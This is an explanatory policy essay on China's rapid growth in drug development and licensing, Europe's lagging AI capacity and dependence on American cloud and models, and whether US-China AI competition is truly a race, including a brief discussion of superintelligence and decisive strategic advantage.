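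Companies based in China started 3% of the world's clinical trials in 2013 and 28% in 2023. These figures come from *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), a report by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which the US Congress created. By 2024 China was starting more trials a year than any other country, according to NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (2026).

It is harder to tell how many of these candidates will become important medicines. In the first half of 2026, China approved 11 medicines with new targets or mechanisms, all developed by Chinese companies. In the whole of 2025, Chinese companies had developed four of the 11 approved. But companies often seek approval in their home market first, so approvals in China favor Chinese developers. The government's targets are better evidence. It wants China to account for at least 25% of the world's first-in-class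 medicines, which work in a way that no previously approved medicine did, so China's share must be lower now. It also wants at least five Chinese medicines to have annual global sales above $1 billion by 2030. By comparison, nearly 70 medicines with sales that high, mostly from Western companies, will lose patent protection between 2025 and 2030.

Outside China, Chinese companies mostly leave the last stages to foreign firms, which buy the right to develop and sell a drug in their markets. Xinhua puts the value of these licensing deals at about $130 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb have each committed more than $16 billion to Chinese partners since the start of 2025, according to *Drugs from China are reshaping biotech. Track the licensing deals here* (Fidler, 2025).

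These totals exaggerate what the buyers pay, because most of the money depends on a drug's success. Germany's Bayer recently agreed to pay Hansoh Pharma $150 million upfront for a cancer drug and up to $3.1 billion later, so less than 5% of the total is certain. If that ratio were typical, the $130 billion would include about $6 billion in upfront payments. Still, the trade is very lopsided. Chinese companies' deals to license foreign medicines have a potential value of just over $2 billion this year, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Drugmakers' Potential In-Licensing Deals to Likely Double to Over USD2 Billion* (2026).

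Europe's strength in these deals is its large drug companies, such as Bayer and the British-Swedish AstraZeneca, which can pay for late-stage trials and sell a medicine worldwide.

Western firms also hire Chinese companies to do research and manufacturing. The largest is WuXi AppTec, which had 38,000 employees and almost $6 billion in revenue in 2023. In a 2024 survey by an industry group, 79% of US biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese contractors for at least part of their manufacturing. That figure would include a company with one small contract as well as one that makes everything in China, so it doesn't measure how heavily companies depend on these contractors.

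### How China rose

Faster permission for early trials helped China a great deal. Since reforms in the 2010s, China has had two tracks for testing drugs in people. A company can apply to the national regulator, or doctors can run a small early trial with their hospital's approval. The second track gives developers human data sooner, and many American companies now run their first human trials in China. An American rule made those data more valuable. Bollyky (2026) told Congress in *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation* that in 2008 the FDA began to accept foreign clinical data in support of US applications, and that China later adopted international trial standards.

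Costs are also lower in China, which Bollyky attributes to economies of scale, cheap inputs and weaker environmental rules. In June 2026, analysts expected Western drug makers to keep working with Chinese companies because of their cost advantages, even after the Pentagon blacklisted WuXi AppTec (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese pharmaceutical firms’ cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist*).

NSCEB found that more than 80% of Chinese PhDs who study abroad return. China has over 100 biotechnology research parks, and the state has treated the field as a priority for 20 years. Government funds for key industries have set fundraising goals of more than $1.5 trillion, although those goals cover many industries and aren't money spent. The state also creates demand through its medical insurance, which supports annual sales of over 170 billion yuan (about $25 billion) of medicines at prices it has negotiated.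 Those sales are four times the level of five years ago.

This history partly supports the view that countries should regulate less to compete, since quicker permission for small early trials probably helped China catch up. But it doesn't follow that regulators should approve medicines on weaker evidence, as the best-known Chinese drug shows.

### Ivonescimab, from Akeso to Summit

Akeso, a company founded in China about 14 years ago, developed a lung cancer drug called ivonescimab. The drug is an antibody that blocks both PD-1, a protein on immune cells that tumors can use to switch those cells off, and VEGF, a protein tumors use to grow blood vessels. Akeso developed it independently and was the first in the world to make a drug of this kind, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Akeso Sinks After US FDA Rejects License Application* (2026).

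In 2022 the American company Summit Therapeutics agreed to pay up to $5 billion for the rights to the cancer drug ivonescimab in the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan (MarketWatch, *The FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer*, 2026). China approved the drug in May 2024. In September 2026 new trial data showed that patients on ivonescimab lived longer than patients on Keytruda, Merck's leading cancer drug (Gardner, *Akeso, Summit cancer drug confirms lung cancer survival benefit*, 2026).

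Summit's first US application was for a different group of patients, whose tumors carry a particular mutation. In that trial the drug slowed the disease, but the main analysis found no statistically significant gain in survival. A later analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.76, meaning that patients on the drug died at about three-quarters the rate of the comparison group, according to secwatch.observer's *FDA issues Complete Response Letter for Summit's ivonescimab BLA in EGFR-mutant NSCLC* (2026), an automated summary of Summit's filing. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence. On November 15 the FDA declined to approve the drug without proof that it helps people live longer. Akeso's shares fell 22% and Summit's 10%.

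Two weeks later, Summit announced that ivonescimab with chemotherapy had delayed the disease's progression longer than Keytruda with chemotherapy in a global trial, though a survival benefit remains uncertain (Gardner (2026), in *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data*). A Chinese company discovered the drug, but an American one is paying to develop it for Western markets, and American regulators decide whether American patients get it. The FDA's demand for better evidence delayed a drug invented in China, so strict standards don't necessarily favor China.

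### The commission's warning

In April 2025 NSCEB warned that the United States had three years to act or might fall behind China for good. Besides trials and suppliers, it cited the market value of Chinese biotechnology firms, which rose 100-fold between 2016 and 2021 to $300 billion, and research on synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms. The US share of the most-cited papers in that field fell from 45% in 2010 to 7% in 2023, while China's rose from 13% to 60%.

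The commission summed up its strategy as "make America innovate faster, and slow China down." It asked for at least $15 billion in federal money over five years to attract private investment. It also wanted the government to simplify approval for familiar products, limit American investment in some Chinese biotechnology, and bar companies that work with national security agencies or the health department from using certain Chinese suppliers.

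The commission's evidence shows that China has risen quickly, but not that a country that falls behind can never catch up. China itself started far behind and went from 3% of trials to 28% in ten years. The commission also accepted that the United States still led overall, with more biotechnology patents and companies than any other country and capital markets four times as large as China's.

The United States has caused some of the damage to its own position. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) points out that the commission finished its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in biomedical research funding and pushed a quarter of the FDA's staff out of government. Restoring that money and staff would help American biotechnology without weakening any safety standard.

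### The BIOSECURE Act

President Trump signed a revised version of the ban on suppliers, the BIOSECURE Act, into law on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense act. Federal agencies may not sign contracts with anyone who uses equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to carry out the contract, and similar limits apply to grants, according to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026). Companies may still hire Chinese contractors for purely private work.

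Earlier drafts of the BIOSECURE Act named companies, but the final act requires the White House budget office to publish a list of companies by December 18, 2026 (Mondaq's *BIOSECURE Act*). The office then has 180 days to issue guidance, and regulators have another year to rewrite the purchasing rules, which take effect 60 to 90 days later. If officials use all the time allowed, the ban will start in August or September 2028. Most existing contracts are exempt for five years, according to Fox Rothschild's *New BIOSECURE Act targets foreign-linked biotech*.

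WuXi AppTec's position is unsettled. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon put it on a list of Chinese military companies, which automatically made it a company of concern. WuXi AppTec called this "mistaken and baseless" (Serebrov, 2026, *Wuxi Apptec insists it's 'not a Chinese military company'*). A federal judge issued a preliminary order in its favor on August 7, and the Pentagon removed it from the list in November. The judge left the Pentagon free to list the company again if it explains its evidence accurately, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026). The budget office could also put the company on its own list.

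In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed to screen or ban some American investments in Chinese biotechnology (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026, *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*). The proposal would affect share purchases but exempt licensing (Barrie, 2026, *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt*), so Western drug companies could keep paying Chinese developers billions of dollars for new medicines.

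### Is China's rise a security threat?

People who call Chinese biotechnology a security threat often group together three problems: dependence on Chinese suppliers, military use or other misuse, and the loss of business to Chinese competitors. The evidence and remedies differ for each problem.

The best-supported concern is dependence on China, mainly for old, cheap medicines. About one in four generic drugs that Americans take relies on key ingredients from China, and some ingredients for antibiotics, blood thinners and cancer treatments come only from China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Grip on American Medicine Cabinets Grows More Entrenched* (2025). Bollyky found that China supplies 92% of the key ingredients for American amoxicillin, a common antibiotic that the United States made almost entirely at home in 2008.

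NSCEB states that the United States imports up to 90% of its most common medicines from China, but also that China supplied at most 28% of US imports of active ingredients between 2014 and 2022. The 90% figure seems to describe a few products such as ibuprofen, so it is a poor measure of overall dependence. The 28% figure may miss Chinese materials in ingredients imported from other countries.

China could exploit this dependence in a conflict. Inventing new drugs faster would do little to reduce it, because the United States needs factories outside China to make existing drugs. In Brookings' *When medicine supply chains become weapons* (2026), the economist Marta Wosińska recommends making the most critical drugs entirely in the United States and buying widely used medicines for chronic conditions from allies. Companies haven't already done this because either option would cost more.

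Licensed drugs create less dependence, because the buyer holds the rights and can arrange production elsewhere. NSCEB opens its report with an imaginary case in which Beijing cuts off a Chinese cancer cure during a crisis over Taiwan, and American companies have to scramble to restart production. They could avoid much of the shortage by building a second factory beforehand.

Misuse is a separate problem. NSCEB reports that Chinese authorities have collected genetic data on millions of people in Xinjiang to identify Uyghurs. In October 2026 the US government banned imports from three companies in the BGI Group, a large Chinese genetics firm, over ties to forced labor in Xinjiang (Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026)). These are reasons to restrict particular companies and protect genetic data. NSCEB's warnings about genetically enhanced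 soldiers are much more speculative.

Trials at Chinese military hospitals raise questions about ethics and data quality. The House's China committee alleges that an investigator at one of these hospitals obstructed FDA inspections in 2021 and 2024 by demanding that inspectors recognize Beijing's claims over Taiwan. In November the committee announced that five large American drug companies had agreed not to start new trials at such hospitals, and it wants the FDA to reject data from trials there (IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026)). Rejecting that data would make the rules for evidence stricter. Engineered pathogens, the gravest misuse risk, also call for more safeguards. NSCEB itself recommends working with China, where prudent, on biological safety standards.

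Losing business to Chinese biotechnology companies is not in itself a threat to American security. When Pfizer licenses a Chinese molecule, an American startup may lose a sale and its investors may lose money. The industry supporters quoted in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee’s Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026) often present such losses as a danger to the nation, and several of them run or fund companies that compete with Chinese ones. Their best argument is that a country that lets its laboratories and factories close may lack them in a pandemic or war. That risk justifies paying to keep specific capacity open, but not trying to win every drug market.

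### Both sides can use the same medicine

Patients and Western companies also gain from Chinese drugs. Companies have up to $236 billion exposed to patent expirations between 2025 and 2030, and Chinese candidates give them replacements sooner and more cheaply. If ivonescimab proves better than Keytruda in the remaining trials, Americans with lung cancer will benefit wherever it was developed. Keeping it out in such a case would protect some competitors but deny patients a better treatment.

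Biotechnology companies race because the first to patent a molecule can stop others from selling it for years. Countries mostly aren't in a race, in the sense of competing for a large benefit that only the first to arrive gets. A cancer drug developed in China works equally well in the United States, an American company can own the rights to it there, and anyone can copy it once the patents expire. The main exceptions are medicines in short supply during a crisis, when a government may keep the first doses for its own people, and military uses that a country keeps secret.

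## Europe: dependence and its own strengths

Europe can gain from AI made elsewhere, just as patients can gain from a drug discovered in China. But a company that licenses a drug can arrange to make it at home, whereas Europeans mostly use the best AI through services that American companies run on their own computers and can switch off. For Europe, "falling behind" therefore means both that its companies earn little from making AI and that its users rely on foreign suppliers.

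### What the ratios measure

The AI Competitiveness Tracker from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute, released in November 2026, divides the EU's value on each measure by the US value.

| Measure | EU as % of US | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People using generative AI | 109 | share of people |
| Businesses using AI | 101 | share of businesses |
| AI research papers | 79 | per person |
| Data center capacity | 31 | total |
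| AI patents granted | 16 | per person |
| Large AI models | at most 9 | per person |
| AI computing power | 7 | total |
| AI computing power | 5 | per person |
| Private investment in AI | at least 5 | share of GDP |

Computing power appears twice, as a total and per person. The EU has about 7% of the American total but only 5% as much per person, because it has more people. The consulting firm BCG doesn't adjust for population in its comparison, because it considers competition in supplying AI largely a matter of scale. The total is the better measure of who can train a frontier model, since training one takes a huge number of chips regardless of population.

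The rates of AI use among businesses are nearly equal, but low. In October 2025 the European Commission reported that only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI. These rates also don't measure how much each business uses it.

The definition of AI talent can change whether the EU or the United States ranks higher. EPIC and IDEAS put the EU's density of AI talent at 34% of the American level, but Euronews' *The AI race* (2026) reports about 30% more AI professionals per person in the EU than in the United States, so the two counts must include different people. A different definition would not close the fourteenfold gap in computing power, though.

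### Behind, dependent or vulnerable

A region is behind if others have more or better technology. It is dependent if it relies on a foreign supplier that it can't soon replace. It is vulnerable if that supplier, or the supplier's government, could plausibly cut it off and do serious harm before a substitute is ready. These conditions often occur together, but they call for different remedies.

Europe leads in chipmaking machines, and others depend on it because only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, reports that a group of European experts wants willing EU countries to use such chokepoints as leverage. This leverage is real, but it would work slowly because chip factories could keep using the machines they already own if the Netherlands stopped exports. The first buyers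 to suffer would include TSMC and the South Korean memory makers, not just American companies. Washington also influences whom ASML may sell to, as the restrictions on China show. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a report on artificial general intelligence, concludes that Europe has "only limited leverage in the AI value chain".

Europe is in the opposite position in cloud services, which rent out computing power and storage. American companies lead this market, according to Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski's *Europe's position in the global AI landscape*. A European hospital or bank may rely on an American cloud for daily work that has nothing to do with AI. Using an American company's data center in Frankfurt doesn't remove the dependence, because the company still controls the service and has to obey American law. Moving to another provider can take months, so a sudden cutoff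 would do great damage. American companies would also lose a large market, which makes a general cutoff unlikely in peacetime.

In mid-June 2026, according to DW, the US government cited national security in ordering Anthropic to block every foreign user from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its best models. Both models are especially good at finding flaws in software, so losing them could leave European defenders with weaker tools than their attackers. Germany's interior minister responded that the country must urgently catch up in AI.

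Europeans could still use other models, but experts advising the EU's AI Office consider models below the frontier "an imperfect substitute" (European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*). One such substitute is Mistral's Large 4, a trillion-parameter model whose weights Mistral has released, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The best American models are stronger, but a European government can run Large 4 on its own computers, and nobody can withdraw its copy. Europeans can do the same with Chinese open-weight models, if they trust them.

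This independence is incomplete, because American companies design nearly all the best chips for running such models. But chips already installed in Europe would keep working if an export ban stopped new deliveries. Europe can therefore reduce its vulnerability without building frontier models, by keeping control of good open-weight models and enough chips to run them.

### Why Europe makes so little AI

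A shortage of capital for growing companies is the best-documented cause. According to *Europe*, a report by the technology investor Prosus, Europe and the United States each produce about 900 new AI companies with venture funding a year. Early-stage funding is also similar, at $4 billion in Europe and $5 billion in the United States. But at the late stage, European companies get $12 billion and American ones $141 billion. American investors lead 73% of the large investment rounds in Europe, so even successful European companies often end up with American owners. Prosus has an interest in attracting money to European technology, but an expert quoted by Euronews also calls finance the main hurdle.

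Capital may be scarce in Europe because investors put less into companies they expect to grow slowly. A European company that expands into a neighboring country often faces another language and different company and tax laws. ECFR's *Deep pockets, DeepSeek, and the EU's digital drift* counts fragmented regulation and the lack of a single digital market among Europe's main obstacles. Martens (2024), of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that the EU's focus on hardware overlooks missing markets, including the large businesses through which a developer could sell a frontier model.

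Electricity and building permits matter most for data centers. Oxford Economics expects the gap between the EU and the United States to widen because of slow planning, scarce risk capital, and a shortage of cheap, reliable electricity and cooling. It considers the Nordic countries and parts of southern Europe attractive alternatives to crowded sites such as Frankfurt and Dublin.

Regulation is the most disputed cause of the gap. The EU's AI Act can't explain most of it, because American companies dominated cloud computing and online platforms long before the act took effect in 2024. Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, told DW that the gap between the American and European economies widened when the United States adopted computers and the internet more fully than Europe did.

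Britain offers a rough test of whether lighter AI rules would close the gap with the US, because it is outside the EU and has no comparable AI law. EPIC and IDEAS put Britain's share of the world's AI computing power at 1.2%. Per person, that is about 8% of the American level, compared with 5% for the EU and about 6% for Japan, which also regulates AI lightly. Lighter rules haven't been enough to close the gap in either Britain or Japan.

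The test doesn't show that every European rule is harmless, since Britain's data protection law resembles the EU's. The AI Office's experts also want more legal certainty about using copyrighted and personal data for training. But making the rules of 27 countries consistent is different from removing safety requirements. The EU has since delayed and loosened parts of the AI Act, but this doesn't help data centers connect to the power grid any sooner.

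The consultancy Technopolis Group adds that talk of Europe's decline can itself deter investors, who may undervalue good companies if they keep hearing that Europe regulates but doesn't innovate. This is plausible, but it can hardly explain a twelvefold difference in late-stage funding.

### Build, buy, specialize or regulate

Some Europeans want to build a frontier model. The Brussels think tank CFG argues for this in its *Frontier AI Initiative*, but it also cites Epoch AI's estimate that from 2027 only organizations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. Catching up and staying level would cost far more than one training run. In 2026, a group of experts whose senior members include Aghion, the German economist Monika Schnitzer and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. It puts the cost of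 a serious attempt at about €800 billion over the first three years, according to Nič (2026) in *Evropa a špičková AI*.

Because of that cost, the strategy concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign frontier models. The AI Office's experts likewise recommend working with trusted partners while protecting Europe's leverage. Guaranteed access is the most realistic way to get the best models soon, but it lasts only as long as the partner is willing to provide it. The American order of June 2026 covered all foreign users, including allies, so Europe would still need a fallback that works without the partner.

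Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, would prefer Europe to specialize in AI for factories, hospitals and vehicles. He thinks this requires engineering knowledge, good industrial data and places to use the technology, and that Europe has all three. Snabe also chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells industrial AI, so the advice suits the company's interests. *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models* (Lemke, 2026) gives the idea some independent support, finding that European AI startups do specialize in areas of industrial strength, though with gaps.

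However, Europe would face strong competition in industrial AI too. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 59% of the world total, and is the leading market for Siemens' industrial AI agent, 凤凰网 reports. Specializing also wouldn't end Europe's dependence if the industrial software ran on an American model.

The remaining position is that Europe should lead through regulation, on the theory that foreign companies will follow European law to reach European customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected some provisions of the AI Act to influence global markets, but not to create a comprehensive international standard. Regulation can make foreign products safer for Europeans, but it can't prevent foreign companies from leaving the European market. EU policy has since moved toward funding industry, and Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) warns that such spending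 decisions are harder for the public to scrutinize than laws.

### The deadline of 12 to 18 months

On November 30, 2026, Snabe presented a blueprint to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. According to the blueprint, as quoted in B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), Europe has about 12 to 18 months to create momentum and direction if it wants to compete for leadership in the responsible development and use of industrial AI. This claim is narrower than the headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), which suggests a deadline for catching up in AI as a whole. Snabe concedes that Europe is "far behind" in developing AI.

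The blueprint presents the period as its own assessment. Its figures show that Europe is behind, with only two notable models in 2025 and less than 5% of the world's AI computing power, but not that an opportunity in factories or hospitals will close in 2028. Europe still has good reason to start soon, because AI was advancing so fast that Snabe delivered the plan four months early, and early suppliers of industrial software can be hard to displace.

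The blueprint's own goals extend well past the deadline. Its target is for the EU to have 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2030. That would require much more than tripling today's capacity. If the world total grew tenfold by then, Europe's would have to grow about thirtyfold. The plan is also non-binding. The public can comment until January 22, 2027, and the Commission will review progress in March, when about four of the 12 to 18 months will have passed.

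### Money promised and delivered

European leaders have been announcing remedies since 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported to the EU on its competitiveness. Draghi found that Europe fails to turn its inventions into commercial products, as EEI's *AI competitiveness* (2026) summarizes. In February 2025 von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion from private investors as well as public budgets.

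The centerpiece is a set of AI gigafactories, which are very large data centers rather than chip factories. The planned number has grown from four, according to Communications of the ACM's *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap*, to as many as seven. By January 2026 the EU had received 76 proposals to host them from 16 countries, but it didn't open the formal call until July 30, about 17 months after launching the plan. The EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion more, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). The total would be little more than a tenth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

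The EU has made more progress with 19 smaller AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. Martens warned in 2024 that the supercomputer network wasn't suited to developing AI models, and that catching up with the leading American computing centers was already too expensive for EU budgets. The Commission also plans to choose one team to train a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters (European Commission's *Commission launches Frontier AI Grand Challenge*). Mistral's Large 4 is already larger than that, though the number of parameters is a poor measure of ability.

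In November 2026 the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to invest in critical technology (EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026)). On December 2 seven European countries launched EFAI, a non-profit research laboratory that will combine public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. The private commitments are a thousandth of the estimated €800 billion needed to catch up with the frontier, so EFAI may produce valuable research but can't match the scale of the leading American companies.

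At the same Paris summit, eight companies including ASML, Mistral, Siemens and SAP backed joint projects. One is a privately funded chip design center that would produce its first designs by 2028. The companies expect the projects to add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's economy between 2030 and 2035, but have not decided how to pay for them, according to *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap with China* (Kitson, 2026).

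The gigafactories would do the most to reduce Europe's vulnerability. Earlier plans called for more than 100,000 advanced chips in each, so seven would hold at least 700,000, only about 12% of the AI chips Nvidia is making in 2026. But if European operators controlled those chips, they could run open-weight models for hospitals, banks and government offices during a cutoff.

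## Whether the competition is a race

A deadline like the 12 to 18 months in Snabe's blueprint for Europe makes sense if latecomers lose something they can't get back, as they do in a race but not in many other competitions.

A contest is a race if the competitors want the same thing, most of its value goes to whoever gets it first, and each competitor adjusts its speed to how close the others are. The winner's advantage can be large or small. An effort that raises a competitor's chance of coming first is worth that increase multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If first place is worth 100, raising the chance by ten percentage points is worth 1 when second place is worth 90, and 10 when second place is worth nothing.

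In ordinary market competition, second place is often worth a lot. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, for example, all sell memory for AI chips. In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other, but there may be no finish line, and a country that falls behind can catch up later. One cause of arms races is the security dilemma, in which what one country does to protect itself makes another feel less safe, so both may arm even though neither wants to attack.

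Politicians often mix these ideas. US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip that opens the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026).

### What the two countries are aiming for

Most Americans think of the finish line as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person. Some look further, to superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people. Leading American developers openly pursue both. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, described them on the podcast as racing one another to get there.

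China's government seems to want to use AI throughout the economy, from factories and hospitals to government offices, rather than build AGI. Chan (2026) told Congress this in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Robots are a priority in the latest five-year plan and for a new $138 billion state venture fund. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption rates of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Meta-Guide's *China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition*.

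That plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's scarce computing power into one project, which a serious state attempt at AGI would probably require.

Spending is weaker evidence of China's aims. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. On average, each American company plans to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. But a company that wanted AGI and couldn't buy enough chips would also spend less, so the difference may reflect export controls and scarce capital as much as priorities.

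The contrast is also less sharp among ordinary companies. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou 2026) summarizes a RAND study that found that only about a fifth of AI developers in either country build general-purpose foundation models. The rest make products for particular tasks. American firms concentrate more on software, health care, science and cybersecurity, and Chinese firms on robots, vehicles, manufacturing and energy. China emphasizes adoption but may not be ahead in it. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys comparing the two countries contradict each other.

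The US government has not settled on AGI as its goal either. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. By that definition, the United States is competing for customers, and it can lead without shutting China out.

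### Chinese laboratories that pursue AGI

Some Chinese developers do want AGI, and DeepSeek is the clearest case. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026), its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company wasn't trying to compete for consumers or business revenue. TechNode's account comes from a circulated transcript of the meeting, but a source gave the South China Morning Post a similar account of Liang's message. Liang also put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, nearly half the total.

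The chief executives of Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai) have also said that they are pursuing AGI. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, convened an event called AGI-Next, which is recorded in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

American and Chinese laboratories may not mean quite the same thing by AGI. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Some prominent Chinese scientists also believe that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, which would make robots a path to AGI rather than an alternative to it. Still, a system that could do most human work would come close to the American definition, and it would have much the same economic and military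 value whatever its makers called it.

The goals of companies and the state could also converge. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues. If Beijing decided that AGI mattered, it would have a capable laboratory to support, though it would still lack chips.

### How the rivals react to each other

DeepSeek seems to watch its American rivals closely, as a competitor in a race would. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* that the company had never raised outside money until the spring of 2026, when alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model led it to seek $7.4 billion.

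Governments react to each other too, most clearly over chips. The American chip restrictions were partly a response to China's AI ambitions, and Chan credits them with turning China's long-standing wish for its own chip industry into an urgent national effort. This looks like a security dilemma, because each government sees its own measures as protection and the other's as a threat.

However, some apparent reactions are justifications after the fact. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks later cited R1 as evidence that the decision was right, but R1 can hardly have caused it.

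Other American decisions don't fit a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the sale of H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to win one. They also see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. Two of them argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the US and China were not in a race to AGI, despite the rhetoric.

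The companies that most adjust their pace in response to each other are probably American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the argument that the real race to AGI is mainly among companies headquartered in the United States. If so, most of the pressure on them would remain even if China slowed down.

### How long first place would last

The case for a lasting advantage starts with AI that does AI research. If a model can help design a successor that is even better at research, progress could keep speeding up. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one when its models make its research five times as fast. Six months later, when the Chinese company reaches the same point, the American company has made as much progress as it used to make in 30 months. The Chinese company is still six months behind, but the difference between their systems is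 five times as large. If research keeps accelerating, that difference keeps growing. America's much larger supply of chips could widen it further, because automated researchers need computing power for their experiments.

The largest possible prize is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). A country with superintelligence might, for example, find all of a rival's nuclear submarines or build a missile defense that stops every warhead. Second place would then be worth very little, and an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that this prospect could push both governments to launch systems they know to be unsafe.

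The advantage might be smaller than this for several reasons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that rivals could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Spies could steal the technology. New weapons would also take time to procure and produce, however clever their designer. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, yet it did not gain control over the Soviet Union. Another Lowy Institute essay draws on this precedent and predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence.

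Imitation has been quick so far, with China usually four to eight months behind. But during this period, companies sold access to their best models soon after making them, and people still did most AI research. Rivals could not distill a company's strongest model if the company kept it for its own researchers. Being first has therefore not yet brought a lasting monopoly, but this is little evidence of what would happen if AI research became mostly automated.

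A lead of a few months is already valuable, both for sales and for fixing software flaws before attackers find them. But being second is valuable too, as the spread of cheap Chinese models shows. On present evidence, the leading American companies are in something close to a race with each other, and DeepSeek and perhaps a few other Chinese laboratories are trying to join it. Their governments are rivals in security and trade but don't yet have a common goal that each is trying to reach first, and automated research is the development most likely to change that.

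### Who gains from calling it a race

Talk of a race can help create one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that both the story of a race and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. ÓhÉigeartaigh went further in a later chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote its conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

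Transformer traces how American companies have used the story of a race with China. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. An official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, with a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI later mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, citing competition with China to support requests as different as faster data center construction and looser copyright rules.

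Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies, so agreeing that there is a race does little to settle what to do. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that democracies reach powerful AI first, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each company's position suits its business.

Transformer acknowledges that it is not neutral. The article draws on its author's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Transformer's main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. But the lobbying the article describes happened in public, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise calls the race framing a critical asset for American AI firms.

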